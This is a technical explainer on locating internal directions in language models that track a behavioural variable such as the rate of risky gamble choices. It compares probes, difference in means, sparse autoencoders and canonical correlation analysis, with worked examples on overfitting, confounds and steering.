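# Finding internal representations that track a chosen behavioural variable

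## Activations, target variables and two ways to search

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Much of this work begins with a quantity measurable from the outside, such as how often a language model takes risks or succeeds at a task. Researchers then look inside the network for something that rises and falls with that quantity. If they find it, they might be able to use it to predict a risky choice before the model makes it, and perhaps also to change that choice.

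Most of what follows uses one example, in which a language model reads a description of two gambles, A and B, one riskier than the other, and answers with a letter. The target variable is how often it picks the riskier one. Real experiments have used similar setups. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) measured the preferences of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, from 3,000 choices between gambles. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) had six models play a slot machine on which players lose money on average.

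### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a vector of *d* numbers, called an activation, where *d* is several thousand in models of this size. In the gambling example, the natural choice is the activation at the last token before the answer, because the model has processed both options by then. The activations from *n* prompts form a table with *n* rows and *d* columns. The target values form a second table, called the reference matrix, with one row per activation. It has one column here, and more if the researcher tracks several quantities at once.

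When the model answers the same prompt twice, the activation before the answer is the same, so any difference between the answers comes from random sampling. The sensible target for a prompt is therefore a rate over repeated answers, or the probability the model gives to the riskier letter, rather than a single choice.

A direction is a vector *w* in the same *d*-dimensional space. Projecting an activation *h* onto it means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products, which gives one number, *w · h*. The search tries to find a *w* for which *w · h* increases with the rate of risky choices.

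It isn't obvious that anything so simple should work in a network full of nonlinear steps. The reason to try is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store features (properties such as "this text is a question") as directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give the familiar illustration from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The features themselves may be complicated functions of the text. Only the last step, from features to activation, has to be linear. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write that step as

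$$f(\ell) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(\ell)\, a_i$$

where $\ell$ is a text, $f(\ell)$ its activation, $z_i(\ell)$ the value of feature *i* and $a_i$ the vector that the network adds in proportion to that value. They separate this from another claim, linear accessibility: for each feature there is a vector $b_i$ such that $b_i \cdot f(\ell)$ gives back $z_i(\ell)$ with a small error.

The vector $a_i$ is the encoding pattern and $b_i$ holds the read-out weights, and the two can point in different directions. Suppose a toy network has two dimensions and stores "risk" along (1, 0) and "size of the prize" along (1, 1). A text with risk 2 and prize 3 has the activation (5, 3). Projecting it onto risk's own encoding pattern gives 5 instead of 2, because the prize adds 3 to the first coordinate. The read-out weights (1, −1) give the correct value, 5 − 3 = 2, because they are at right angles to the prize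 vector. Garg and colleagues show that, in general, a feature's read-out weights must be nearly orthogonal to the encoding patterns of the other features, while the encoding patterns themselves may overlap a good deal.

An encoding pattern *a* and read-out weights *b* transform differently when the coordinates change, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If *h* becomes *Ah*, then *a* becomes *Aa*, but *b* becomes $A^{-\top}b$. The two are easy to confuse because code stores both as arrays of *d* numbers. Yao, Li and Liu conclude that "linear representation" names a family of hypotheses, and that evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for another.

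It is still unclear how much of a network represents features as linear directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of this hypothesis, in which some features are approximately linear directions, from a strong one, in which all or nearly all are. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by some thirty researchers, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues count the success of linear methods as support for the weak version and cite counterexamples to the strong one. Some features also need more than one dimension. For example, language models can arrange the days of the week in a circle, which requires a plane. We therefore can't assume in advance that a model represents willingness to gamble as a single direction.

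### More features than dimensions

A space of *d* dimensions has room for at most *d* directions at right angles to one another, but language models presumably need far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, they represent features as directions that are only almost at right angles. A high-dimensional space holds an enormous number of such directions, though the features then overlap.

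Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in networks small enough to inspect. One network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, it represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, because features that seldom occur together rarely interfere with each other. This required a nonlinear step at the output to filter out small errors. A purely linear network kept only the most important features, however rarely they were active.

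Garg and colleagues bound the capacity. If at most *k* of *m* features are active at once, about $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to read all of them out linearly, up to a constant that depends on the error one accepts, and the true minimum can't be much lower. So the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. An unrestricted decoder would need only roughly $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions, so *linear* read-out requires meaningfully more.

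Because of superposition, a projection onto a direction for risk will usually include small contributions from other active features. Researchers call this interference.

### Input, task and behaviour

The rate of risky choices is a behavioural variable, whereas the earlier targets were features of the text. What a match means depends a lot on which kind of target the researcher has chosen.

An input target is a property of the model's input that the researcher knows before running the model, such as the chance of winning gamble A. A task target is a quantity that the prompt doesn't state but the network has to compute to do the task, such as the difference in expected value between the gambles. A model that reliably picks the better gamble must have computed something like this difference, unless it uses a shortcut. A behavioural target is a measure of the model's output, such as the rate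 of risky choices.

Behavioural targets are the easiest to misread, because behaviour has many causes and each of them correlates with it. If a model takes more risks when the prize is large, a direction for prize size will predict the rate of risky choices well even if it does not represent an appetite for risk. Lee and colleagues faced a version of this problem with one of their measures, the average share of its balance that a model bets. That share rises as the balance shrinks, even when the bet stays the same, so a direction that only tracked the remaining money would have looked like a direction for aggressive betting.

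A search of the late layers can also find a direction that only reflects the model's answer. The final step of a language model is, apart from a rescaling, a linear map from the last activation to a score for every possible token, so the score for "A" minus the score for "B" is already a projection of that activation. If A is the riskier gamble in every prompt, the search will find a "risk direction" that fits very well but only tracks the preference for one letter over the other. Shuffling the order of the options fixes this, but late activations must still carry the answer, so finding it there doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

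Someone who labels a direction "risk-seeking" is naming a statistic about choices, but the label suggests a disposition. Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" to describe a pattern of play and make no claim about craving. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) give a similar warning about deception in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where they distinguish knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. Similarly, a direction that responds to text about gambling tracks an input, not a tendency to gamble.

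### Searching with the target

Sharkey and colleagues divide the field's methods into those that start with a concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, and those that first split the network into parts and then work out what the parts do.

A simple way to start from the concept is to train a probe, a small model that predicts the target from activations. For the gambles, this could be a linear regression of the rate on the *d* entries of the activation, and its coefficients are read-out weights. An even simpler method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation for the prompts with the lowest rates from the average for those with the highest. The result is a displacement, which is closer to an encoding pattern than to read-out weights. It also reflects anything else that differs between the two groups, such as prize size if the high-rate prompts have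 larger prizes. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weights on the activations and weights on the columns of the reference matrix that maximise the correlation between the two projections.

All three will find something, because with 200 gambles and several thousand entries per activation, an unrestricted linear regression can in general fit any target perfectly, including random numbers.

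### Decomposing first

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the older way to decompose activations without a target. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. Risk may not be among the leading components, since the wording of the prompt might well cause more variance. The ranking also depends on the units, as Yao and colleagues note, because stretching one coordinate increases its variance. PCA also can't return more directions than there are dimensions, which is a serious limitation if superposition is real.

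A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to get around that limit. It is a small network with two layers, trained on a great many activations from a model that stays fixed. The encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, the latents, and sets any that would be negative to zero. The decoder holds one direction per latent and rebuilds the activation by adding up those directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs to minimise

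$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|W_i\|$$

where *x* is the activation, $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction, $f_i(x)$ the value of latent *i* and $W_i$ its direction. The first term punishes poor reconstruction. The other punishes the use of many latents at once, so the SAE learns to explain each activation with a few of them. On Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model of the AI company Anthropic, they trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average fewer than 300 were active on a given token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance.

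Theory gives some reason to expect a decomposition of this kind to have a right answer. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes that each activation is a sum of at most *K* feature directions and that the features occur in sufficiently rich combinations. Under these assumptions, any dictionary other than the true one that efficiently trades off its size against the length of its descriptions must use at least 2*K* entries for some inputs. This result does not establish that real activations satisfy the assumptions, or that SAE training would find the right dictionary if they did.

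An SAE's latents come without names, so researchers usually label each one by looking at the text on which it is most active. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, did this for 36,864 latents of an SAE for the small model SmolLM2. They ran 1.7 million sentences through it, kept the 16 contexts that activated each latent most strongly and had another language model write a short description. Templeton and colleagues also had a language model score how well their descriptions fitted the text. This procedure can mislead because people and language models are good at finding a theme in the text they are shown. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which annotators gave very different meanings to the same direction depending on which dataset the examples came from.

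A further difficulty with a behavioural target is that the labels describe *input*. The label "casinos and betting" may be accurate even if the latent has no connection with how the model bets. The alternative is to ignore the labels and correlate every latent with the rate of risky choices. But with 200 gambles and a million latents that are pure noise, we should expect about fifteen to show a correlation stronger than 0.3 in either direction.

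Risky versus safe is a scale with two ends. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) argue in *AbsTopK* that, because its latents can't be negative, a standard SAE tends to split such a scale into two latents, one for each end, or to lose one end altogether. Someone looking for a single latent that tracks the whole range could therefore miss a representation that exists.

### Does it predict, is it specific, does the network use it?

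Whichever way a direction turns up, the same three questions apply to it.

A representation should be tested on whether it predicts the target on new data. The examples above with 200 gambles show why a good fit on the data used for the search is not evidence of this. The new data should also be independent of the search data. Lee and colleagues split their data by game, so that rounds from one game never appeared on both sides of the split. Their read-out from SAE latents predicted the share of the balance that Gemma-2-9B bet on the slot machine with an $R^2$ of 0.167 on unseen games. This is a real but weak signal, since 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

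A representation that seems to track the target may instead track a correlated variable, such as prize size. The researcher has to think of the likely correlated variables and remove their influence or hold them fixed, though no list of them is ever complete. Lee and colleagues removed the influence of the balance and the number of rounds played before fitting anything, so their 0.167 is what remained after that.

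A direction that predicts the variable may not affect the model's choices, because an activation can contain information that no later layer uses. To test whether the network uses the direction, researchers add it while the model runs (steering) or remove it (ablation), and check whether the choices change more than they would for a random direction of the same size. Lee and colleagues found that pushing activations along their read-out direction did not change the bets, whereas pushing them along a difference in means computed from the model's own betting did.

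The toy network from earlier shows one way in which good read-out weights can work poorly when added to activations to change behaviour. Its weights for risk were (1, −1), and they recovered risk exactly. But (1, −1) is twice the risk vector (1, 0) minus the prize vector (1, 1), so adding it to an activation raises risk by two units and lowers the prize by one. If the network's choice depends on both, the effects of these changes may partly cancel.

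## What canonical correlation computes

The statistician Harold Hotelling introduced canonical correlation analysis (CCA) in the 1930s to relate two sets of measurements on the same items. Neuroscientists, for example, use it to relate people's brain scans to their questionnaire answers. For a language model, the items are prompts, and the two sets are the activations and the reference matrix. The name "reference-guided CCA" describes this use of the ordinary algorithm. Sapkota, Thapaliya and colleagues use a similar name for a different method in *Multimodal Imaging Feature Extraction with Reference Canonical Correlation Analysis Underlying Intelligence*. Their method correlates two kinds of brain image to search for features that underlie intelligence.

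### The objective and its solution

Let *X* be the table of activations, with *n* rows and *d* columns, and *Y* the reference matrix, with *n* rows and *q* columns. Subtract from every column its mean. Then let $S_{xx}$ be the covariance matrix of the activations, $S_{yy}$ that of the reference columns, and $S_{xy}$ the *d* × *q* matrix of covariances between the two. For weights *w* on the activations and *v* on the reference columns, the two projections *Xw* and *Yv* have the correlation

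$$\rho(w,v) = \frac{w^\top S_{xy}\, v}{\sqrt{w^\top S_{xx}\, w}\;\sqrt{v^\top S_{yy}\, v}}$$

CCA finds the *w* and *v* that maximise the correlation between the two projections. Their lengths don't affect the correlation, so the usual convention is to scale them so that each projection has variance 1.

The denominator makes the problem awkward, and a step called whitening removes it. To whiten the activations is to multiply them by $S_{xx}^{-1/2}$, which gives new coordinates that are uncorrelated with one another and all have variance 1. No direction then has an advantage merely because the activations spread out along it. In the formula this means writing $w = S_{xx}^{-1/2}a$ and $v = S_{yy}^{-1/2}b$, which turns the correlation into

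$$\rho = \frac{a^\top M\, b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}, \qquad M = S_{xx}^{-1/2}\, S_{xy}\, S_{yy}^{-1/2}$$

The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, solves this. It factors *M* as $U R V^\top$, where *U* and *V* each have columns of length 1 at right angles to one another, and *R* is diagonal with non-negative entries in descending order. The first entry of *R* is the highest correlation that any pair of projections can reach. The first columns of *U* and *V*, $u_1$ and $v_1$, give the pair that reaches it, and the corresponding weights on the original activations are $w_1 = S_{xx}^{-1/2}u_1$.

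The second columns give the pair with the next highest correlation among projections uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on, for at most min(*d*, *q*) pairs. The directions are orthogonal in the whitened coordinates, but in the original activation space $w_1$ and $w_2$ usually aren't, so ablating $w_1$ will normally change the projection onto $w_2$ as well.

CCA treats the two tables alike. Wang, Smallwood and colleagues (2018) emphasise in *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* that swapping them changes nothing and that neither side counts as the cause. The correlations also stay the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates on either side, because whitening undoes the change. This is useful for the activations, since PCA's results depend heavily on the choice of units. On the reference side, it means that if the two columns are the rate of risky choices and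 the average stake, CCA gives the same projections as it would for their sum and difference. The first pair of projections tracks whichever mixture of the columns the activations predict best, and that mixture may not match either column. A researcher interested in one particular column is better off analysing it on its own.

### One target column

With a single target, $S_{yy}$ is just a number and *M* has one column, so there is nothing left to decompose. The solution is

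$$w \propto S_{xx}^{-1}\, S_{xy}$$

With one behavioural measure, the CCA weights are the coefficients of ordinary least-squares regression, up to scale, and the canonical correlation is the square root of the regression's $R^2$. *Computational Inference for Directions in Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Kessler and Levina, 2023) introduces CCA through this equivalence, as a regression with several responses at once. Reference-guided CCA on a single measure is therefore an unpenalised linear probe, so a CCA result and a regression result on the same data are not two separate pieces of evidence. CCA adds to regression only when there are two or more behavioural measures.

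Suppose now that the target is binary, with 1 for prompts on which the model usually gambles and 0 for the rest. Let *p* be the share of ones, δ the difference between the two mean activations and $S_w$ the covariance within the groups. Then

$$S_{xy} = p(1-p)\,\delta, \qquad S_{xx} = S_w + p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top$$

and the standard formula for the inverse of such a sum gives

$$S_{xx}^{-1}\delta = \frac{S_w^{-1}\delta}{1 + p(1-p)\,\delta^\top S_w^{-1}\delta}$$

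The denominator is a number, so *w* points along $S_w^{-1}\delta$. This is the direction used by linear discriminant analysis, which is the best possible classifier when both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance.

If we leave out the whitening and maximise the covariance of the projections instead of their correlation, with *w* and *v* of length 1, we get the first component of partial least squares. For a single target column, this gives $w \propto S_{xy}$, which for a binary target is the direction of δ, the difference in means. A least-squares probe therefore differs from a difference in means only by the factor $S_{xx}^{-1}$.

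Ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights, moves continuously from one to the other:

$$w_\lambda \propto (S_{xx} + \lambda I)^{-1} S_{xy}$$

At λ = 0 this is regression. As λ grows, λ*I* dominates $S_{xx}$, where *I* is the identity matrix, and the direction approaches that of $S_{xy}$. Regularised CCA adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the covariance matrix of each table. Tuzhilina, Tozzi and Hastie (2020) adapt it to variables that are correlated in groups, such as measurements from the same region of the brain, and give shortcuts for computing it when tables have very many columns.

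### A worked example

Let *y* be the target, with variance 1, and *s* a nuisance variable, say the size of the prize, with variance 9. The two are independent. A network with only two activation entries stores them as

$$x_1 = s, \qquad x_2 = y + \tfrac{s}{3}$$

The covariances follow from the definitions:

$$S_{xx} = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_{xy} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

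The first principal component lies along (0.94, 0.35) and accounts for 92% of the total variance. It is almost entirely prize size, and its correlation with *y* is 0.11. The covariance direction $S_{xy}$ is (0, 1), because $x_1$ has no covariance with the target. Projecting onto it gives $x_2$, in which *y* and the leftover *s*/3 have equal variance, so the correlation with *y* is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. CCA multiplies $S_{xy}$ by the inverse of $S_{xx}$ to get (−1/3, 1), and projecting onto that direction gives $x_2 - x_1/3$, which equals *y*.

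| Method | Direction | Correlation with *y* |
|---|---|---|
| First principal component | (0.94, 0.35) | 0.11 |
| Covariance direction | (0, 1) | 0.71 |
| Ridge, λ = 9 | (−1/6, 1) | 0.89 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (−0.3, 1) | 0.995 |
| CCA or least squares | (−1/3, 1) | 1 |

The entry $x_1$ contains no information about *y*. It gets a weight because it measures the contamination in $x_2$, so the read-out can subtract that contamination. The target *y* contributes only 1 of the 11 units of variance in these activations. A canonical correlation of 1 means that a linear read-out recovers the target, but the target may still be a minor part of what the layer represents.

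The example flatters CCA, since it has no noise and we know every covariance exactly.

### Why the read-out isn't the encoding pattern

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe nearly the same situation in brain recordings. One electrode picks up a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. The best read-out subtracts the second from the first. Anyone who reads the weights as a map of the signal will conclude that it is present at both electrodes, and the researchers give the hypothetical example of a surgeon who uses such a map to decide where to cut. In a second example, the averages of two conditions differ only in the first channel, yet the optimal classifier gives the second channel twice as much weight as the first. This raises the correlation with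 the condition from 0.83 to 0.92.

Their remedy is a formula that turns any set of read-out weights *W* into encoding patterns *A*:

$$A = S_{xx}\, W\, S_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$$

where $S_{\hat{s}}$ is the covariance of the values that the weights read out. For a single least-squares direction the factor $S_{xx}$ cancels the inverse inside *w*, and what remains is proportional to $S_{xy}$. The covariance direction, which did worse than CCA as a read-out, is thus the encoding pattern. For a binary target it is the difference in means. The weights and the pattern are guaranteed to be parallel only if the activation entries are uncorrelated and have equal variances, and real activations don't satisfy that.

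In the worked example the pattern is (0, 1), which is indeed the vector that the network adds per unit of *y*. Steering with it raises *y* by one unit and leaves *s* alone. Steering with the read-out weights moves the prize size as well, as in the earlier toy network, because

$$\left(-\tfrac{1}{3},\, 1\right) = \tfrac{10}{9}\,(0,\, 1) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{3}\,\left(1,\, \tfrac{1}{3}\right)$$

and (1, 1/3) is the vector for *s*. Steering along the read-out therefore raises *y* by 10/9 and lowers the prize size by 1/3. That side effect is small, a ninth of a standard deviation of *s*. But a read-out from thousands of entries may contain a great many such corrections, and steering applies all of them at once.

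The pattern also mixes in *s* when *y* and *s* are correlated. If their correlation is 0.3, their covariance is 0.9. The read-out weights stay at (−1/3, 1), since $x_2 - x_1/3$ still equals *y*, but the pattern becomes (0.9, 1.3), which is the vector for *y* plus 0.9 times the vector for *s*. It now describes what tends to accompany *y* in this set of prompts, so steering with it will enlarge the prize as well as the appetite for risk. Haufe and colleagues state that the formula can't repair a bad separation of the sources. It is better to use a set of gambles in which prize size and risky choice are uncorrelated.

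The same distinction appears in Bach and Jordan's probabilistic version of CCA (2005), in which hidden variables generate both tables. *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) points out that the best-fitting parameters of this model are loadings, the statisticians' word for encoding patterns, which rebuild the data from the hidden variables. The weights compute the hidden variables from the data.

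This version also gives a meaning to the size of a canonical correlation. According to *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026), one can treat each pair of projections as a shared variable plus independent noise, with the shared variable accounting for a fraction ρ of the variance on each side. A correlation of 0.64 would then mean that 64% of the variance in each projection is shared. But this interpretation assumes that the noise is split equally between the two sides. A model with all the noise in the activations, or all of it in the behavioural measure, fits the data equally well.

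### Overfitting

Researchers have to estimate the covariances from samples, and with high-dimensional activations this goes wrong quickly. Take activations with 4,096 entries, a common width, and 5,000 independent samples in which both the activations and the target are pure noise. The expected in-sample $R^2$ of the regression is

$$\frac{d}{n-1} = \frac{4096}{4999} \approx 0.82$$

or a correlation of about 0.9. The reason is geometric. Once we subtract its mean, the target is a vector in a space of 4,999 dimensions, and the activation columns span 4,096 of them. A random vector has, on average, 82% of its squared length inside a subspace of that size. To bring the figure down to 0.05 one would need about 82,000 samples, and they would have to be independent, which neighbouring tokens of the same text are not. With several reference columns the first canonical correlation is higher still,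 because CCA also chooses the mixture of columns that fits the noise best.

Overfitting also makes the estimated direction less accurate. Suppose a real direction explains 10% of the target's variance, so that predictions from the true weights correlate with the target at 0.32. If the activations are roughly Gaussian, predictions from the weights that regression estimates on these 5,000 samples will correlate with the target at only about 0.05 on new prompts. Noise in the 4,096 estimated covariances with the target would cause much of this loss even without whitening. Whitening adds to the loss because it relies on an estimated covariance matrix with more than eight million distinct entries. If the activations happen to have the same variance in all directions, the plain covariance direction, which skips whitening, reaches about 0.10. This is one reason why the difference in means can beat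 a probe in practice.

*Integrative Analysis of Non-Euclidean Data* (Buenfil, 2025) gives an example from brain imaging of how far in-sample and cross-validated correlations can differ. The data were scans of 1,003 people and 150 measures of their lifestyle, demographics and psychology. A variant of CCA designed for such data found a first pair with an in-sample correlation of 0.259. The correlation was 0.075 under cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on one part of the data and tests on another. Buenfil also used cross-validated correlations to choose the number of principal components, so 0.075 may be a little optimistic. Standard CCA with a ridge penalty on the behavioural measures reached 0.051.

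Testing on held-out data is the most important remedy because it measures prediction directly. Ridge regularisation improves the weights themselves, provided the researcher chooses λ on data separate from the final test.

A permutation test repeatedly shuffles the rows of the reference matrix and redoes the whole fit to see what correlations arise by chance. On the noise data above, the shuffled fits would also give an $R^2$ of about 0.82, so the original 0.82 would be unremarkable. The shuffling has to preserve the structure of the data, so if several rows come from one game, they must move together. Kessler and Levina report that for CCA with several columns, the simple version of the test produces too many false positives for every canonical correlation after the first, as Winkler and colleagues demonstrated in 2020.

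A significant test also shows only that some relation exists. It gives little information about how accurate the direction is, and Kessler and Levina note that statisticians have far fewer tools for assessing that accuracy. They propose refitting CCA on many random resamples of the data to see how much each weight varies. The sign of a canonical pair is arbitrary, and two pairs with similar correlations can swap places from one resample to the next, so they have to align the solutions before comparing them.

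The other common remedy is to reduce the activations with PCA first. With 100 components instead of 4,096 entries, the $R^2$ expected from noise falls to 0.02. However, PCA may discard a target with low variance. In the worked example, the popular rule of keeping 90% of the variance would keep only the first component, which correlates with *y* at 0.11, and discard the second, which correlates with *y* at 0.99 and could not be recovered later in the analysis. Buenfil concedes that reduction without supervision may lose small signals that are highly correlated with the other table. Liu (2022), in *Improved interpretability of brain behavior CCA with Domain driven Dimension Reduction*, also warns that the resulting CCA components can be hard to interpret.

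Ridge has a milder version of this bias. It multiplies the regression coefficient on a component with variance ℓ by ℓ/(ℓ + λ), so it shrinks low-variance components most but never removes one. That seems preferable when the target may be a small part of the activation. Some studies of trained agents still use PCA. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026), for example, uses it to reduce both tables before CCA. A weak correlation after PCA doesn't rule out a representation in the discarded components.

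### Building the reference matrix

The practice of correlating recordings with an artificial reference is well established in research on brain-computer interfaces. A person looks at one of several lights that flicker at different rates, and the electrical activity of the brain oscillates in step with that light. A computer then has to work out which light it was. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Two-stage frequency recognition method based on correlated component analysis for SSVEP-based BCI*, describe the standard method, which they credit to Lin and colleagues. For each candidate frequency *f* it builds a reference matrix with the columns

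$$\sin(2\pi f t),\ \cos(2\pi f t),\ \dots,\ \sin(2\pi N_h f t),\ \cos(2\pi N_h f t)$$

where *t* is time and $N_h$ is the number of harmonics, the multiples of *f* at which the brain also responds. The method runs CCA between the recording and each reference in turn and picks the frequency with the highest correlation. The dataset that Zhang and colleagues used had 35 people, 64 electrodes and 40 lights between 8 and 15.8 Hz.

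Each frequency needs both a sine and a cosine because the delay between the light and the brain's response is unknown. A weighted sum of the two can produce a wave with any delay and height, and CCA chooses the weights. CCA can therefore match any weighted sum of the reference matrix's columns, so the columns should span every version of the target that the researcher counts as the same variable, and no other signals.

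The days of the week are a good example of a variable that benefits from more than one column, since a language model may arrange them in a circle. A single column with the numbers 1 to 7 would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends of a line. Two columns, cos(2π*k*/7) and sin(2π*k*/7) for day *k*, allow CCA to find the plane of the circle. For categories without an order, every category but one can have its own column of zeros and ones. If the researcher suspects that a layer responds to moderate risk more than to either extreme, the rate of risky choices and its square can be separate columns. Adding columns also makes it easier to fit noise, and a reference with a separate column for every prompt would correlate perfectly with anything.

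Brain researchers also build references from data. One method that Zhang and colleagues describe replaces the sine waves with the average of a person's earlier recordings at each frequency. The best-performing extension of CCA before their own combined the two approaches. An average fits the individual better, but it also contains whatever else stayed constant across the recordings, so a match with it is harder to interpret. *A toolbox for decoding BCI commands based on event-related potentials* describes another design, in which each column marks one moment after an event. The weights *v* then show how the response develops over time. For a slot machine, the columns might mark one round after a loss, two rounds after a loss and so on, and the weights would show how long a loss remains detectable in the activations.

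A reference may also consist of many behavioural measures. Wang and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Smith and colleagues related brain connectivity in about 500 people to a large set of cognitive, demographic and lifestyle measures. One pair of projections was significant, and its behavioural side ran from intelligence and memory at one end to certain lifestyle measures at the other. Using many measures is appealing because it can reveal an axis like this one, which nobody had specified in advance. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) applies the idea to the internal states of a navigation agent. The drawback is that the researcher has to name the axis afterwards, as with a latent of an SAE. Wang and colleagues also caution that adding or removing a single variable can change the solution considerably, so it is wise to choose the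 measures before looking at any results.

Sampling noise in the measured behaviour also limits the correlation. Suppose that a model's true rates of risky choice average 0.5 across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the researcher estimates each rate from ten answers. The true rates have a variance of 0.04, and sampling adds 0.021. Even an activation that encoded the true rate perfectly would have a correlation of at most $\sqrt{0.04/0.061}$, about 0.81, with the measured rate. With a hundred answers per prompt, the limit rises to 0.97. Reading the rate from the model's own probabilities for the two letters avoids this sampling noise.

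### CCA between two networks

Most uses of CCA on neural networks measure how similar two layers or two networks are, so both tables contain activations and there is no target variable. Two networks trained from different starting points have no neurons that correspond one to one, but CCA can still compare them because it is invariant to changes of coordinates.

SVCCA, the best-known method of this kind, first removes low-variance directions from each layer with a singular value decomposition, then runs CCA and averages all the canonical correlations into one similarity score (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018, *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*). Morcos and colleagues found the plain average misleading because many of the canonical directions were still changing long after a network's accuracy had levelled off, which suggests that they are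 noise. They therefore weight each correlation by how much of the layer's output its projection accounts for. By this measure, five image classifiers trained on correct labels were more alike in their later layers than five trained on randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise.

Such a comparison produces a score from directions that have no labels, so a high score between two networks does not show whether either represents risk. The weighting is still worth borrowing, because a researcher who finds a near-perfect canonical correlation for some target would do well to report what share of the activation the corresponding direction accounts for.

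CCA can also be used to speed up language models. Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, apply it to the input and output of each attention layer, the part of the network that moves information between tokens. Where the correlations are high, a fixed linear map can replace the layer. They prove that, when the output has no more dimensions than the input, the relative error of the best such map is at most the sum of $1-\rho_i^2$ over the canonical correlations. The bound is loose, because the relative error can't exceed 1 while the sum can be much larger, but they need it only to rank the layers. Replacing 12 attention layers in an 8-billion-parameter model made it 32% faster and reduced accuracy by less than 1%. For a single target column, the relative error equals $1-\rho^2$, the unexplained share of the variance.

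### Controlling for confounds

A high canonical correlation may come from a confound, a variable that affects both tables. Suppose the measured behaviour in the worked example is *t* = *y* + *s*, because the model takes more risks when the prize is large. CCA on *t* returns the weights (2/3, 1) and a correlation of 1. The projection's correlation with *y*, the part the researcher wanted to track, is only 0.32.

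If the researcher has recorded *s*, the simplest fix is to regress it out of the target, which leaves *y* and returns the weights to (−1/3, 1). If the researcher also cleans the activations by regressing out *s*, $x_1$ vanishes, $x_2$ becomes *y*, and the weights (0, 1) appear perfect. On ordinary activations, which still contain the prize size, those weights correlate with *y* at 0.71. Fitting a read-out on cleaned activations does not train it to cancel the confound, so researchers should test and use it only on cleaned activations.

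*Canonical Representational Mapping for Cognitive Neuroscience* presents a method for this problem. Like CCA, it maximises the correlation between two tables, but it also controls for unwanted variance, such as shared noise or irrelevant task conditions. One application relates a language model's activations to electrical recordings from inside the brains of people listening to a story. Nearby words share context, so the activations change gradually over time. Brain signals also change gradually. Two series that drift will often correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated, and the method controls for this.

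Such methods can only control for what someone has recorded. Buenfil removed nine known confounds, and the squares of the continuous ones, from the behavioural measures, but still suspected that the main result might reflect how restless people became during a 15-minute scan. Such methods can also control for too much. If a model's willingness to gamble works through its response to the prize, removing prize size removes part of what is being studied. The algebra can't distinguish confounds from variables that are part of the mechanism.

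### A nonlinear version

The methods so far find straight directions. *A Correlation Analysis Approach to Finding Interpretable Latent Representations* (Buenfil and Lila, 2026) introduces partially linear invertible CCA, which drops this restriction on one side. The reference side is still a linear combination of measured variables, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. On the other side, a nonlinear function converts the data into coordinates, ordered by how strongly they correlate with the reference. The function must be invertible so that the coordinates keep all the information in the data. Invertibility is hard to enforce, so in practice Buenfil and Lila approximate the problem with generative models such as a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few random variables and reconstructs it.

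Buenfil's dissertation compares the method with an ordinary variational autoencoder on cortical thickness measurements from 700 people. Both reconstructed the data well. The ordinary autoencoder never saw the reference, and its coordinates did not correlate with the 150 behavioural and demographic variables. The new method found coordinates that did correlate with them in 300 further people, using 50 of the variables. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee a representation of the variable one cares about. The size of the gap depends on the data, however, since the ordinary autoencoder's coordinates also correlated well with the reference on artificial images of rings and discs.

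When applied to activations, a flexible enough nonlinear map can compute the target from the quantities that determine it, even if the network never does. For instance, it could compute a gamble's expected value from its prizes and probabilities. A high correlation is therefore weaker evidence that the network represents the target than it would be with linear methods, which mostly avoid this problem. Moving one of the new coordinates by a fixed amount also changes the activation differently depending on where it starts, so there is no single vector to add for steering.

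## Tests in which the true variables are known

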